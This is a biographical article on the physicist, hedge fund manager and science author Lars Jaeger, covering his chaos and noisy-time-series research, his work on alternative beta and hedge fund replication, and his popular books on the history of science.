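# Lars Jaeger (1969–2024), physicist, investment manager and science author

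## Studies and research in physics, 1969 to 1997

Lars Jaeger (1969–2024) was a Swiss-German physicist, investment manager and science author. Until 1997 he worked in theoretical physics, mostly on chaos and noise. He then moved into quantitative finance and took part in the debate over the sources of hedge fund returns. From 2014 until his death in June 2024 he also wrote popular books on science, technology and society, most of them in German.

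### Education and the doctorate

Jaeger was born in Heidelberg on 7 August 1969. He studied physics and philosophy at the University of Bonn and at the École Polytechnique, a French engineering school just outside Paris. He then earned a doctorate in theoretical physics and did postdoctoral work at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden. There he worked on non-linear dynamics, the study of systems whose response is not proportional to the input.

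It is unclear which university awarded Lars Jaeger's doctorate. His own website described it as a degree "from" the Dresden institute, and InformIT's *Lars Jaeger*, an author page on a publisher's bookselling site, also credits a Max Planck institute. But Max Planck institutes do not award doctorates, and their doctoral students take the degree at a university. The Heidelberg student newspaper ruprecht, which interviewed him in 2017, clearly links only his postdoctoral work to Dresden. None of these biographies gives the thesis title, the year, the supervisor or the university, and searches have found no copy of the thesis.

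Publication lists of the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems include two later doctoral theses, from 2007 and 2008, that were submitted to the University of Wuppertal, so Jaeger may have submitted his there too. The most likely supervisor is Holger Kantz, who co-wrote at least three of Jaeger's papers and whom the institute lists as head of its research unit for nonlinear dynamics and time series analysis. Both the university and the supervisor are guesses.

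### Lasers first, then chaos

Jaeger's publication list has eight physics papers from 1995 to 1999. The first two, both in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, concern matter in laser pulses. The 1995 paper is about "shape dependencies", presumably how the outcome depends on the way a pulse's intensity rises and falls. The 1996 paper is about the role of quasistationary states in the motion of molecules in intense pulses.

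Left alone, a molecule can stay at a fixed energy level indefinitely. In a strong laser field, it can break apart or lose an electron, so the level decays. If the decay is slow, physicists can still treat the level as a state with a definite energy, called a quasistationary state, and add a decay rate to describe how fast the molecule leaves it. A short pulse complicates this description because the field, and with it the decay rate, changes while the molecule is still responding.

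The other six papers are about chaotic systems. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. One of the simplest examples is a rule that squares a number, doubles the square, subtracts the result from 1, and repeats these steps with the new number. From almost any starting number between −1 and 1, the values wander over that whole range without settling down. A small error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps.

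InformIT names quantum field theory as a third field, alongside atomic physics and chaos. None of the papers on his list are about it. The phrase may refer to unpublished work he did as a student, but nothing in print shows that he did research in the field.

### Recovering a rule from noisy data

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity taken at successive moments. Much of the chaos work starts from the practical question of whether a fixed rule suspected to lie behind such a series can be recovered when every measurement is slightly wrong. Jaeger and Kantz addressed this in *Unbiased reconstruction of the dynamics underlying a noisy chaotic time series*, published in the journal *Chaos* in September 1996. The word "unbiased" refers to a problem with the standard method, whose results are off in a consistent direction however much data is collected.

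A case without chaos shows why. Suppose each value of some quantity is 0.9 times the previous one, plus a small random push that keeps it from decaying to zero. An observer who does not know the 0.9 plots each reading against the previous one and uses ordinary least squares to fit the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. With enough error-free readings, the slope comes out at 0.9.

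Now let the instrument add an error of its own to every reading, independent each time. Say the true signal has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) and the error has a variance of 0.25. The least-squares slope is one number divided by another:

- On top is the covariance of successive readings, a measure of how far they move together. The error in one reading has nothing to do with the error in the next, so the errors average out and the covariance stays at 0.9 × 1.
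- Underneath is the variance of the readings themselves. Here the error does count, and the figure rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The slope is therefore 0.9 × 1/1.25 = 0.72, and a million more readings would only bring the estimate closer to 0.72. Least squares puts all the error in the later reading of each pair and treats the earlier one as exact. That cannot be right in a time series, because every reading is the later value in one pair and the earlier value in another.

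The figure of 0.72 is the best multiplier for predicting the next noisy reading from the last one. That may be enough for forecasting, but it is the wrong figure for a physicist who wants the law of the system.

In the chaotic rule given earlier, measurement errors can distort the estimated multiplier enough to change the kind of behavior it produces. Suppose the observer knows the form of the rule and only has to estimate the multiplier, which is 2. If the instrument's errors follow a bell curve and are typically a tenth the size of the signal, least squares gives about 1.94. If they are about a third the size of the signal, it gives about 1.50. With that multiplier, the system's values alternate between two separate bands, whereas the true system's values cover the whole range.

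The straight-line case is easy to correct, at least when the size of the instrument's error is known. Subtracting 0.25 from 1.25 returns the slope to 0.9. Chaotic rules are curved, though, so the error affects the fit in ways that a single subtraction does not undo. The alternative is to change the cost function, the quantity that the fit minimizes. Kantz and Jaeger (1997) did this in *Improved cost functions for modelling of noisy chaotic time series*, published in *Physica D* a year after the *Chaos* paper.

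The textbook version of the idea allows for errors in both readings of a pair. It measures the distance from each pair to the nearest point on a candidate curve in any direction, whereas ordinary least squares measures only vertically, and picks the curve with the smallest total of squared distances. Kantz and Jaeger formulated new minimisation problems to deal with noise in the earlier readings. They tested them on simulated and experimental data and reported a strongly reduced bias in the estimated parameters, even when the measurement noise was large. This result is more modest than the "unbiased" of the 1996 title. The method estimates the parameters of "a given model", an equation whose form the researcher has already chosen.

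### When the noise is in the system

The noise described so far affects only the measurements. Noise can also act on the system itself, so that each disturbance affects all later motion. Physicists call this dynamical noise, and a method that corrects for one kind of noise can fail on the other. In the straight-line example, the textbook correction just described would give a slope of 1 instead of the true 0.9, because it treats random pushes that really move the system as measurement error. Kantz and Jaeger discussed dynamical noise as a separate topic, and distinguishing it from measurement noise remained a research problem. In *On the proper reconstruction of complex dynamical systems*, Boettcher, Peinke and colleagues (2006) offered a new approach for data that contain both.

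Two of Jaeger's other papers from 1997 concern dynamical noise directly. The one in *Physical Review E* is about finding deterministic models of chaotic motion under "interactive" noise. The other, in *Physica D*, deals with homoclinic tangencies and non-normal Jacobians.

Many chaotic systems have a fixed point, which stays put unless something disturbs it. Some paths lead into it and others lead away. *A Bayesian nonparametric approach to the approximation of the global stable manifold* (2019) gives the usual definitions for a system in the plane. The stable manifold is the set of points that end up at the fixed point as time runs forward, and the unstable manifold is the set that ends up there as time runs backward. Both are curves, which chaotic motion stretches and folds until they meet again elsewhere. Where they touch without crossing at an angle, they form a homoclinic tangency, which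 amplifies noise.

The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes how a small disturbance changes over one step, and "non-normal" means roughly that its characteristic directions are not at right angles. Near a tangency, the shrinking and stretching directions almost coincide, so the Jacobian is strongly non-normal. A disturbance can then grow greatly for a while, even if it should die out according to the standard long-run test. For example, in a system where one step turns a disturbance (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b), every disturbance shrinks by half per step in the long run, but (0, 0.01) first becomes (0.1, 0.005), which is about ten times as large.

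An attractor is the set of states on which a system eventually settles. Noise does limited harm in a hyperbolic system, where the stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly apart. Doubling the noise carries such a system about twice as far off its attractor, according to Kraut and Grebogi in *Stability Properties of Nonhyperbolic Chaotic Attractors under Noise*. Systems with tangencies are non-hyperbolic and lack this protection, and in practice virtually all chaotic attractors appear to be non-hyperbolic. Kraut and Grebogi write that how far noise carries a system off its attractor matters for tasks such as noise reduction and parameter estimation, the fitting problem described above.

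Jaeger's last physics paper, published in *Physical Review Letters* in March 1999, reported a laboratory verification that noise deforms a chaotic attractor, the shape on which a system's motion settles. Noise that the system itself amplifies, far more at some places than at others, can change this shape, whereas instrument errors only blur the picture of it and leave the motion unchanged.

Tangencies also appear in Jaeger's most abstract paper, a letter with Kantz in the *Journal of Physics A* in November 1997. Some lists of his work give its title as "New results on generating partitions of two-dimensional maps", while the reference list of *Symbolic partition in chaotic maps* (2021) gives "Structure of generating partitions for two-dimensional maps". A partition divides the space of possible states into regions, each labelled with a letter, so that the system's motion can be recorded as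 a string of letters, one for each step. The partition is generating if the full string uniquely identifies the starting point. For the one-number rule above, a single cut at zero gives a generating partition, because the rule's curve turns over there.

Rules that move a point around a plane and can be run backwards have no such turning point. Peter Grassberger and Kantz conjectured that homoclinic tangencies could take its place, so that a line joining them would make a good cut. *From template analysis to generating partitions I* describes numerical support for the idea and the main difficulty with it. Every tangency produces others as the system moves forward or backward in time, and someone has to choose which to join. One proposal was to use only "primary" tangencies, those where the two curves bend least compared with all their forward and backward copies.

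The question remains open in general. According to *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (July 2026), rigorous proofs that such partitions exist cover only hyperbolic systems. Research on reconstruction from noisy data also continues. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) contains a proof that, among several noisy measurements, those that are more predictable in a precise sense allow a reconstruction with smaller average error.

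### Why he left

By the time most of these papers came out, Jaeger was leaving physics or had already left. Twenty years later, an interviewer from ruprecht asked him why he had given up academic science to explain it to others. He first cited the narrowness of his work in theoretical and mathematical physics, where past a certain point the topics interested only about five or six people in the world. He thought many young scientists start out euphoric, each feeling like the new Einstein, and at some point notice that they are merely competing with the postdoc next door. He remained enthusiastic about science even as his enthusiasm for his own research faded. Career planning, he added, also played a part.

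His figure of five or six people was an exaggeration. *Modeling noisy time series*, a study of physiological tremor (the slight natural trembling of the body), and *Modelling Chaotic Data* (2011) both cite the 1996 paper, though they too were written by specialists for specialists. Both the question and his answer also leave out his move into finance, which came between physics and popular science. The narrowness of his research explains why he left physics, but apart from the remark about his career, he gave no reason for choosing finance. He entered the field in 1997 at Olsen & Associates, a quantitative research firm in Zurich.

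## Hedge funds and alternative beta, from 1997

Jaeger spent two years at Olsen & Associates, where, according to InformIT, he designed mathematical models for trading, portfolio management and risk control. He then moved into hedge funds. These are lightly regulated investment funds, usually for wealthy or institutional clients, that may borrow, bet on falling prices and trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Jaeger came to argue that hedge funds earned most of their returns by taking identifiable risks, and that investors could get the same returns for much lower fees.

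### From Zurich to GAM

He next worked at Credit Suisse Asset Management, handling risk management and quantitative analysis for hedge funds and managed futures (funds that trade futures contracts). Members of its team for alternative investments (those other than ordinary shares, bonds and cash) left to set up saisGroup, which built portfolios spread across several hedge fund managers. Jaeger co-founded the firm and ran its risk management.

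In late 2001 saisGroup merged with Partners Group, a larger alternative asset manager in the Swiss canton of Zug. Jaeger started there in January 2002, according to the CV that GAM (2014) published when it later hired him. He was a partner for eight years. In early 2010 his part of the business split off as Alternative Beta Partners, also in Zug, with Jaeger as chief executive. Besides hedge fund strategies, the new firm worked on insurance-linked securities, such as bonds that pay high interest but lose value if a hurricane strikes. He published papers on these securities in the *Journal of Alternative Investments* in 2010 and 2011.

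GAM, an international asset manager, announced on 7 November 2014 that Jaeger had joined it with two colleagues from Alternative Beta Partners, Pierre-Yves Moix and Stephan Müller. The announcement does not mention a purchase of their firm. Jaeger became head of alternative risk premia in Zurich. He left in 2023, according to the obituary in *Newsletter IV/2024*, published by BAI, the German trade association for alternative investments. He had sat on BAI's scientific committee since 2010.

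### The case for transparency

His first finance book, *Managing Risk in Alternative Investment Strategies* (2002), and several articles from 2001 and 2002 were about risk control. Hedge fund managers at the time told clients little about what they held, so clients could judge them only by past returns. Jaeger and Pease (2008), in *Alternative Beta Strategies and Hedge Fund Replication*, list funds that had excellent returns before they collapsed, including Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 and Amaranth in 2006. Pension funds and other institutions have a legal duty to the people whose money they invest. Jaeger thought they could not responsibly buy a product whose profits nobody would explain.

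*The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies*, by William Fung and David Hsieh, in a 2003 book that Jaeger edited, shows how past returns can mislead. Fung and Hsieh studied funds that exploit small price differences between bonds, and how their returns depended on the credit spread, the extra interest that riskier companies pay over the US government. They estimated that, as of mid-1997, the average fund earned about 0.96% a month when the spread was steady and lost about 4.4% in a month when it rose by one percentage point. The spread had stayed within a range of 1.1 points over the previous ten years, so a rise of a full point looked very unlikely, but data back to 1970 show that such moves were much more common. In 1998 the spread rose by 1.1 points in under four months. Fung and Hsieh calculated that this alone would account for about a third of LTCM's 44.8% loss in that period.

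Jaeger's practical remedy was the managed account, which the client owns and the manager may only trade in, whereas an ordinary hedge fund puts the client's money into a pool that the manager controls. The client can see every position, and an independent risk team can value the holdings and check that the manager keeps to the agreed limits. Jaeger designed and ran one of the first platforms for such accounts in 2000, and managed accounts were among his responsibilities at Partners Group. But some managers refuse to show their positions to anyone, so a client who insists on seeing them has fewer managers to choose from.

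### Alpha, beta and alternative beta

Seeing what a fund holds also helps show where its profits come from. Beta is the part of a return that comes from exposure to a known, systematic risk. Alpha is the part left after accounting for all known exposures, and investors usually credit it to the manager's skill. Alternative beta is the return earned for bearing systematic risks that ordinary share and bond portfolios do not capture.

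A hypothetical fund earns 8% a year more than cash. Its exposure to shares is 0.4, so it tends to gain or lose 0.4% when the share market rises or falls by 1%. It also lends to risky companies and sells options. Selling options is like selling insurance, because the fund collects regular premiums and pays out when prices move sharply.

| Source of return | Exposure | Return on the risk, above cash | Contribution |
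|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.4 | 6% | 2.4 points |
| Credit | 0.5 | 4% | 2.0 points |
| Option selling | 0.6 | 5% | 3.0 points |
| Alpha (what is left) | – | – | 0.6 points |
| Total | | | 8.0 points |

The size of the alpha depends on which risks the analyst knows about. Someone who considered only shares would report an alpha of 5.6 points. Adding credit brings it down to 3.6, and adding option selling to 0.6. Jaeger believed that much of what investors had taken for skill was return from risks they had not counted. His list of alternative betas included the extra return on small companies over large ones, cheap shares over expensive ones, and high-interest currencies over low-interest ones. It also included the payment futures traders receive for taking on price risk that commercial firms want to shed.

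Fung and Hsieh had evidence that the choice of risks matters greatly. They tested trend followers, funds that buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. The returns on eight major asset classes, including shares, bonds and gold, explained about 1% of the month-to-month variation in these funds' returns. They then tried a set of options that pay the difference between the highest and lowest price over a period, which is what a trend follower with perfect foresight would earn. The returns on these options explained 48%. Trend followers seldom buy such options, but the funds and the options both make money when prices move a long way.

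### Who coined the term

Lars Jaeger's website credits him alone with coining "alternative beta" in 2003. BAI's obituary calls him the first to use it "together with" Fung and Hsieh. The printed evidence favors Fung and Hsieh. In a chapter with "Alternative Betas" in its title, they develop the concept from their own earlier models. They cite a chapter by Jaeger and a co-author in the same book, but only for its account of where hedge fund returns come from.

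Jaeger's 2008 book is also evidence against crediting him alone with the term "alternative beta". In the preface and first chapter, he described the book as the first on replication, as far as he knew, and his fund as the first of its kind. He introduced the term in that first chapter too, but did not say he had invented it. As editor of the 2003 book he may have helped to choose the wording, and his own chapter may have used it, but that would justify at most a share of the credit.

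The idea also went by other names. Clifford Asness, a founder of the American investment firm AQR, distinguished strategies based on skill from those that offer "hedge fund betas" in *An Alternative Future*.

Sources disagree about which 2003 book contains Hsieh and Fung's chapter *The Risks in Hedge Fund Strategies*. Duke University's catalog places it in *Managing the Risks of Alternative Investment Strategies*, published by Prentice Hall. Jaeger cited it as part of *The New Generation of Risk Management for Hedge Funds and Private Equity Investment*, published by Euromoney. He is more likely to be right, since he edited the Euromoney book, and the Duke entry looks like a mix-up with his 2002 Prentice Hall book.

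### What it meant for fees

Hedge funds have usually charged 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. Suppose the fund in the example does so, its 8% return is before fees, and cash earns no interest. The annual charge takes 2 points, and the performance fee takes a fifth of the remaining 6, or 1.2. The client pays 3.2 points in fees to a manager who adds 0.6, and keeps a return of 4.8%.

Hedge fund replication copies the systematic part of a fund's return with cheap, liquid instruments and fixed rules. A product with the same three exposures and no alpha would earn 7.4 points. After the 1.5% fee that Jaeger assumed, the client would keep 5.9. The hedge fund would need an alpha of about 2 points to match that.

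Jaeger estimated that replication would save investors 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points a year on funds that earn 9% to 18% before fees and get 80% of that return from beta. This is plausible, because standard fees on such returns come to 3.4 to 5.2 points, which is 1.9 to 3.7 points more than the replication fee.

He identified two further savings for clients of funds of funds, which spread money over many hedge funds. The first is on performance fees. If half the money gains 20% and the other half loses 20%, the client has made nothing, but the winning managers still take a fifth of their gains, or 2% of the client's money. Jaeger put the usual cost at 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The second is on borrowing, because some hedge funds pay interest on loans while others in the same portfolio earn a lower rate on spare cash. Running all the strategies in one portfolio avoids this difference,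 which he put at another 0.4 to 0.8 points.

Jaeger was selling the cheaper product when he made these estimates. He told his readers this and asked them to judge the argument regardless of who was making it.

### The 2005 paper

Jaeger and his colleagues started the Partners Group Alternative Beta Strategies fund in 2004. In the Winter 2005 issue of the *Journal of Alternative Investments*, he and Christian Wagner published "Factor Modeling and Benchmarking of Hedge Funds: Can Passive Investments in Hedge Fund Strategies Deliver?" The paper made Jaeger's name in the field and won the Martello award, the journal's prize for the best paper of the year.

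The method is regression, which finds the set of exposures that best fits a strategy's past returns:

return = alpha + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + error

Each F is the return on one risk factor, such as shares or credit, and each b is the strategy's exposure to it. To replicate the strategy, an investor leaves out the alpha and the error and holds the factors in the proportions given by the b's. Jaeger and Wagner compared alpha to dark matter. Nobody observes alpha directly, and its size is what remains after subtracting everything that can be identified.

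The models did well for funds that combine bets on rising and falling shares, and for funds that specialize in betting on falling ones. They did poorly for "equity market neutral" funds and for managed futures. A market-neutral fund deliberately cancels its exposure to the market, which leaves little for the factors to explain. A futures trader may bet heavily on rising prices one month and on falling prices the next, so the average exposure is near zero. Models of this general type explained between about 35% and 90% of the variation.

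The simplest strategies need very few factors. In *Will Hedge Funds Regress towards Index-like Products?*, Fung and Hsieh (2007) studied funds that buy some shares and bet against others. They reported that two factors, the US share market and the gap in returns between small and large companies, explained over 80% of the variation in the average fund's returns. But a high figure does not guarantee a good investment, because a copy can rise and fall in step with the original and still earn less every year.

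Jaeger did not consider the models a major advance on earlier academic work, but he thought the question of whether investors could trade on them was new. In 2008 he answered it with "a strong, though qualified, 'Yes'", saying that investors could copy the beta but not the alpha. By then investment banks had begun to sell their own replication products.

Jaeger and Pease calculated that hedge funds had earned 8 to 10 percentage points a year more than cash in the seven years before 2001, but only 3 to 4 points more from 2001 to 2007. The funds' weak periods had also coincided with falls in the share market, when they were supposed to protect investors.

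### Objections and later results

One objection to copying by regression is that hedge funds keep changing their positions. Suppose a fund cuts its exposure to shares from 0.8 to 0.2, and six months later someone estimates the exposure from the last 24 months of returns. The estimate will be about 0.65, because 18 of those months come from before the change. If shares then fall by 10%, the fund loses 2% and the copy 6.5%. Fung and Hsieh found a real case in an index of funds of funds, whose exposures changed in March 2000, around the peak of the dot-com boom. They had to fit separate models to the periods before and after.

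Jaeger accepted this criticism of the banks' products. In an interview for Euromoney's *Hedge fund replication comes under fire*, he said that his own approach did not start from replication. He chose a risk that markets pay investors to bear and wrote a trading rule to collect the payment, without trying to match any index. He was still criticising replication in December 2013, when he told Gravrand (2013), in *Misconceptions about hedge fund replication, Part 3*, that the statistical copying of an index had been flawed from the start. His method avoids having to guess what hedge funds hold, but it does not aim to match their returns, and someone still has to decide how much money to put into each strategy.

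A harder problem is that a researcher who tries enough factors will find some that fit the past by luck. Fung and Hsieh's model of trend followers held up only partly when they tested it on new data. It had explained 48% of the variation in returns in the years used to build it, up to 1997. From 1998 to mid-2006, the correlation between its forecasts and the actual returns was 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation.

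Jaeger insisted on an economic reason for each return, which gives some grounds for expecting the return to continue. Firms that use futures to protect themselves against price changes, for example, should be willing to pay for that protection next year as well. But an investor can also think of an economic reason after seeing which strategies made money.

The remaining objection is that a replicated strategy leaves out the manager's skill. Jaeger agreed, but said that real alpha is much rarer than investors believed. He recommended investing mainly in cheap replicated strategies and adding a few carefully chosen managers.

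Academic research has been more favorable to managers than he was. Barras writes in *Hedge Fund Performance under Misspecified Models* that studies generally find strong positive alphas. Since the databases usually record returns after fees, that would mean managers have on average more than earned their fees. But Barras adds that any model used to measure alpha probably omits some of the risks that hedge funds take. As in the invented example above, an omitted risk that earns a high return shows up as alpha. The databases also include only funds that chose to report, which tends to raise the average return.

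Tests of replication have given mixed results. Hasanhodzic and Lo (2007), in *Can Hedge-Fund Returns Be Replicated?*, built copies of 1,610 funds from six common factors. The copies came close for some types of fund but not for those that invest in emerging markets or bet on events such as mergers. Researchers at EDHEC, a French business school, later called such copies' performance "systematically inferior". Beer (2013), in *Hedge Fund Replication*, disputed this with results from live products, though he ran a firm that sold them. *Factor-based replication of hedge funds using a state-space model*, a thesis from the University of Cape Town, used a method that lets exposures change over time, but the copies still earned less on average than the indexes they followed and lagged them in most periods.

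These tests are about copying indexes or individual funds, an approach Jaeger had turned against. An older product, the Merger Fund, is closer to what he had in mind. Open to ordinary investors since 1989, it follows set rules for betting that announced takeovers will go through. From April 2003 to June 2006 it returned 0.52% a month after all costs, according to Fung and Hsieh. An index of hedge funds with the same strategy returned 0.42% a month, before the index provider's own fee. The comparison covers only one such product over little more than three years.

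His complaint that clients were paying high fees for ordinary market risk has held up better. In 2023 the analyst Nicolas Rabener examined an index of hedge funds that buy some shares and bet against others, and found that it had a correlation of 0.71 with the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. On average, the hedge fund index gained 0.16% for each 1% rise in the market and lost 0.25% for each 1% fall. A mix of an index fund and cash would have moved by the same proportion in both directions.

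## Books on the history of science, blogging and public speaking, 2014 to 2022

Jaeger published his first book for general readers shortly before he joined GAM, while he was still running Alternative Beta Partners. It came out as an e-book in August 2014 and in hardback a month later. By the end of 2022 he had published nine such books, all while working in finance. A literary agency placed at least one of them, and a consultant advised him on its concept and text. Four of the nine are about technology and its consequences, starting with "Supermacht Wissenschaft" in 2017. The other five are mainly about the history of science and what science has in common with spirituality.

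### History as a way into science

The first book was *Die Naturwissenschaften* (2015), a "biography" of the natural sciences. Springer Spektrum published the 471-page book for readers with no prior knowledge. It starts from the worry that modern society depends completely on science while most decision-makers and intellectuals know little about it.

Jaeger thought that the general public could understand even quantum mechanics, and that the best way to explain such a theory was to describe how it arose. Abstract theories began as answers to concrete questions. Quantum theory, for instance, began with the question of why hot objects glow in the colors they do. A reader who knows the question can see what the theory is for without following all the mathematics.

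In *Die Naturwissenschaften*, the section on the "gifted Mr. Galileo" is about how science acquired a new method and a new language, presumably experiment and mathematics. Jaeger's background as a physicist shows in the chapter lengths, with 80 pages on the new physics and six on the revolution in medicine. Ernst Peter Fischer, an emeritus professor in Heidelberg, praised the book as wonderfully written, but the publisher printed his comment as an endorsement, so it hardly counts as an independent review.

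### What science and spirituality share

Springer Spektrum also published *Wissenschaft und Spiritualität* in 2016, though the book is dated 2017. Jaeger argues that science and spirituality have more in common than divides them, because both look for answers to the same great questions, such as how the world began and how consciousness arises from the brain's network of neurons. In *Science and Spirituality*, an essay about the book, he complained that people in search of wisdom would sooner read "The Tao of Physics" than physics. They seem to be the readers he hoped to reach.

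Jaeger divided the subject into "meaning", "history" and "intention", and called this a deliberate simplification. Meaning covers the existential questions that both traditions address, and history covers their common past. He explained intention least clearly, but it seems to cover what people should do with their knowledge, especially with new technologies.

Jaeger argued that science had from the beginning sought to reduce suffering, bring joy and understand the mind. Many intellectuals applaud Buddhist teachers for giving spiritual life the same aims. He added that science had probably reduced suffering more than any other intellectual tradition, and suggested that anyone who doubted this imagine having an infected tooth root in a 13th-century monastery.

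In *Das Dilemma der modernen Wissenschaften*, an essay from about 2017, Jaeger argued that science gives people enormous power but no values to guide its use and no sense of a higher purpose. He did not expect the market to provide these either, because he thought its "invisible hand" took no account of basic human values. He concluded that scientists and entrepreneurs could not shape the future alone, and that people also had to understand the stories that give life meaning and hold societies together, including religious traditions.

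Jaeger used the word "spirituality" for an inner attitude that was neither religious nor transcendent. He took it from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of "intellectual honesty", which means seeing the facts honestly, examining one's own beliefs, and facing their consequences without pretending that everything will turn out well. He was not calling for a return to religion, and when ruprecht asked whether science could serve as a religion, he said no. He did not want to leave the word "spirituality" to believers alone, but he wanted them to take part in the debate about new technologies.

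His definition makes the thesis easier to defend and less interesting. If spirituality means honest and open thinking, every good scientist is spiritual by definition. Finding the same attitude throughout the spiritual traditions would be more surprising, since many of them ask followers to accept certain things on faith.

Honesty does not supply the missing values either. Two people can be equally honest about the facts of gene editing and still disagree on whether parents should choose their children's traits. Jaeger looked to history for an answer. He believed that human rights and the equality of men and women came from the discovery that there is no God-given truth. But someone who doubts all inherited truths can also doubt equality, so doubt alone cannot have produced these values.

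### The four virtues

Intellectual honesty returns in *Sternstunden der Wissenschaft* ("Great Moments of Science"), which Südverlag, a publisher in Konstanz, brought out for general readers in 2020. There it belongs to the first of four virtues on which, according to Jaeger, scientific thinking rests:

1. **Turning away from dogma.** Scientists doubt what authorities declare to be true, and accept that they may be wrong themselves.
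2. **Trusting one's own observation.** Scholars could once speculate endlessly about how many teeth a horse ought to have, when simply looking was out of the question.
3. **Searching for the big picture.** Single observations have little power until someone connects them through general laws, which Galileo realized were written in mathematics.
4. **Applying knowledge for the good of humanity.** Technology should improve people's lives.

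Jaeger traced these virtues to antiquity. He thought that medieval Europe lost them and that European scholars took centuries to redevelop them. He called the discoveries after 1650 a harvest, possible only because the virtues were established by then.

He defended this claim largely with cases of societies that lacked or lost a virtue. One chapter is about why China and India lost their lead, and includes a section titled "Practice without theory". Another is about the decline of science in the Islamic world after Alhazen, whose work on optics Jaeger considered a forerunner of Europe's scientific revolution.

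The first chapter is about the loss of ancient learning. Its central figure is Hypatia, a mathematician and philosopher in Alexandria whom a mob of Christian monks murdered in 415. Jaeger also examines three accounts of how the city's great library was destroyed: Caesar's fire in 48 BC, the emperor Aurelian's demolitions in 272, and the Arab conquest in 642. He thinks it more likely that the library declined slowly because people in late antiquity lost interest in understanding the world scientifically.

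By Jaeger's figures, the number of titles available around the Mediterranean fell from more than a million to at most 1,000. The last cause was the change from papyrus to parchment. Papyrus rots in damp conditions, so scribes had to keep copying the old scrolls. Parchment lasts longer but was expensive, and scribes transferred only works that the Church approved of. Most mathematical texts did not contradict Church teaching, but they disappeared too, because Christian thinkers had no interest in them.

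This is more careful than the chapter's title, "The Taliban of the Middle Ages". Jaeger also blames war, migration and fire. His figures can only be rough estimates because so few records survive from the period. He puts Hypatia's death in October, but historians usually date it to March.

The fourth virtue fits the argument badly. Jaeger admitted that it was still incomplete, since people use technology to harm others and have unintentionally changed the climate. But if science has flourished without it since 1650, science cannot depend on it as it depends on doubt, observation and mathematics. It is better understood as a demand on scientists and those who use their work.

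The Berlin biochemist Ferdinand Hucho (2021) reviewed the book for the journal BIOspektrum in *Buchrezension zu: Sternstunden der Wissenschaft*. His summary named only two foundations of science, mathematics and skeptical observation. The review is entirely favorable. He admired Jaeger's ability to show large trends without getting lost in detail, and highly recommended the book.

Jaeger also had a political purpose. He believed all four virtues were under attack at once in the West. Dogmatic movements were gaining followers, and people believed fake news even when it contradicted their own experience. Society was splitting into bubbles, each with its own truth, and autocratic governments were using digital technology to oppress their citizens. He hoped readers who saw how long rational thinking had taken to develop would be more willing to defend it.

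Jaeger knew well that his advice to trust one's own observation has a limit. Relativity and quantum theory contradict everyday experience, and physicists accept them because of measurements that few people could make or check themselves.

### The crisis around 1900 and Emmy Noether

Jaeger took up that limit in *The Stumbling Progress of 20th Century Science*, which Springer published for general readers in 2022. The German edition, *Die Neuentdeckung der Welt*, appeared the same year. When the young Max Planck asked in the 1870s whether he should study physics, one of his teachers told him there was not much left to discover. Within a few decades, physics, mathematics and biology had all lost basic certainties. In mathematics, Georg Cantor proved that for every collection there is a larger one, so a collection of everything would have to be larger than itself.

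Jaeger argued that scientists had reached the limit of what they could see directly, and that the four virtues were no longer enough without a fifth, "intuitive genius". He thought great advances come from constant sober work combined with occasional inspired and sometimes irrational ideas. This is plausible for people like Planck and Einstein, but a history of breakthroughs naturally contains the hunches that succeeded, and probably far more failed. Genius is also an odd virtue because people cannot acquire it by practice, as they can learn to doubt or observe.

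Jaeger's biography of Emmy Noether, one of the geniuses in that book, came out the same year, also from Südverlag, and was written for non-mathematicians. In *Emmy Noether*, an essay made up of the biography's preface and afterword, he argued that she belongs with the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century and remained little known mainly because she was a woman. He had already written about her on his blog around 2017.

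Noether (1882–1935) helped to create modern algebra. In 1918 she also published the theorem that bears her name, which connects symmetries with quantities that never change. A ball on a frictionless table is a simple case. Its momentum, mass times velocity, changes at a rate set by how its stored energy V varies with its position x:

rate of change of mv = −dV/dx

On a level table, V is the same everywhere, so the right-hand side is zero and the momentum stays constant. On a tilted table, V depends on position, so the symmetry is gone and the ball speeds up or slows down. Noether proved the general rule for a wide class of physical systems. For example, if the laws are the same at every time, energy stays constant.

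Göttingen, then the world center of mathematics, at first let her lecture only under the names of male professors. She received her first paid teaching post in 1923, at 41, and never became a full professor in Germany. Jaeger thought she would deserve both the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, if she were working today.

Discrimination clearly explains why she had no chair, but only partly why the public does not know her, since few people outside mathematics can name any algebraist of her time. One reviewer found the biography readable and fair in its account of her work, but repetitive in places.

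Only two independent reviews of Jaeger's history books have been found, that review and Hucho's, and neither is by a historian of science. His broadest claims, about the Middle Ages, the four virtues and the role of genius, have therefore had little expert criticism.

### Blog, teaching and talks

Jaeger published far more of his writing on his own website than in books. He blogged there in German and English, with many essays in both languages. In early 2023 the blog had 18 pages of about ten posts each. The order of the posts suggests that he published about one every three weeks between 2017 and 2023, and more often in periods such as the autumn of 2020, although the blog is usually described as fortnightly.

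In 2021 Jaeger blogged about the floods in Germany and Switzerland, meat from 3D printers, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's decision to turn down a 225,000-euro prize from Abu Dhabi. Other posts covered nuclear fusion, artificial intelligence, the discovery of X-rays and the 200th birthday of the bicycle.

He also wrote regularly for SciLogs, the blog platform of the magazine publisher Spektrum. He told ruprecht that the public could already debate science there. He complained that newspapers spent days on the World Economic Forum in Davos but hardly reported on scientific congresses. He wanted schools to teach current scientific questions too, and hoped above all to reach people in their twenties.

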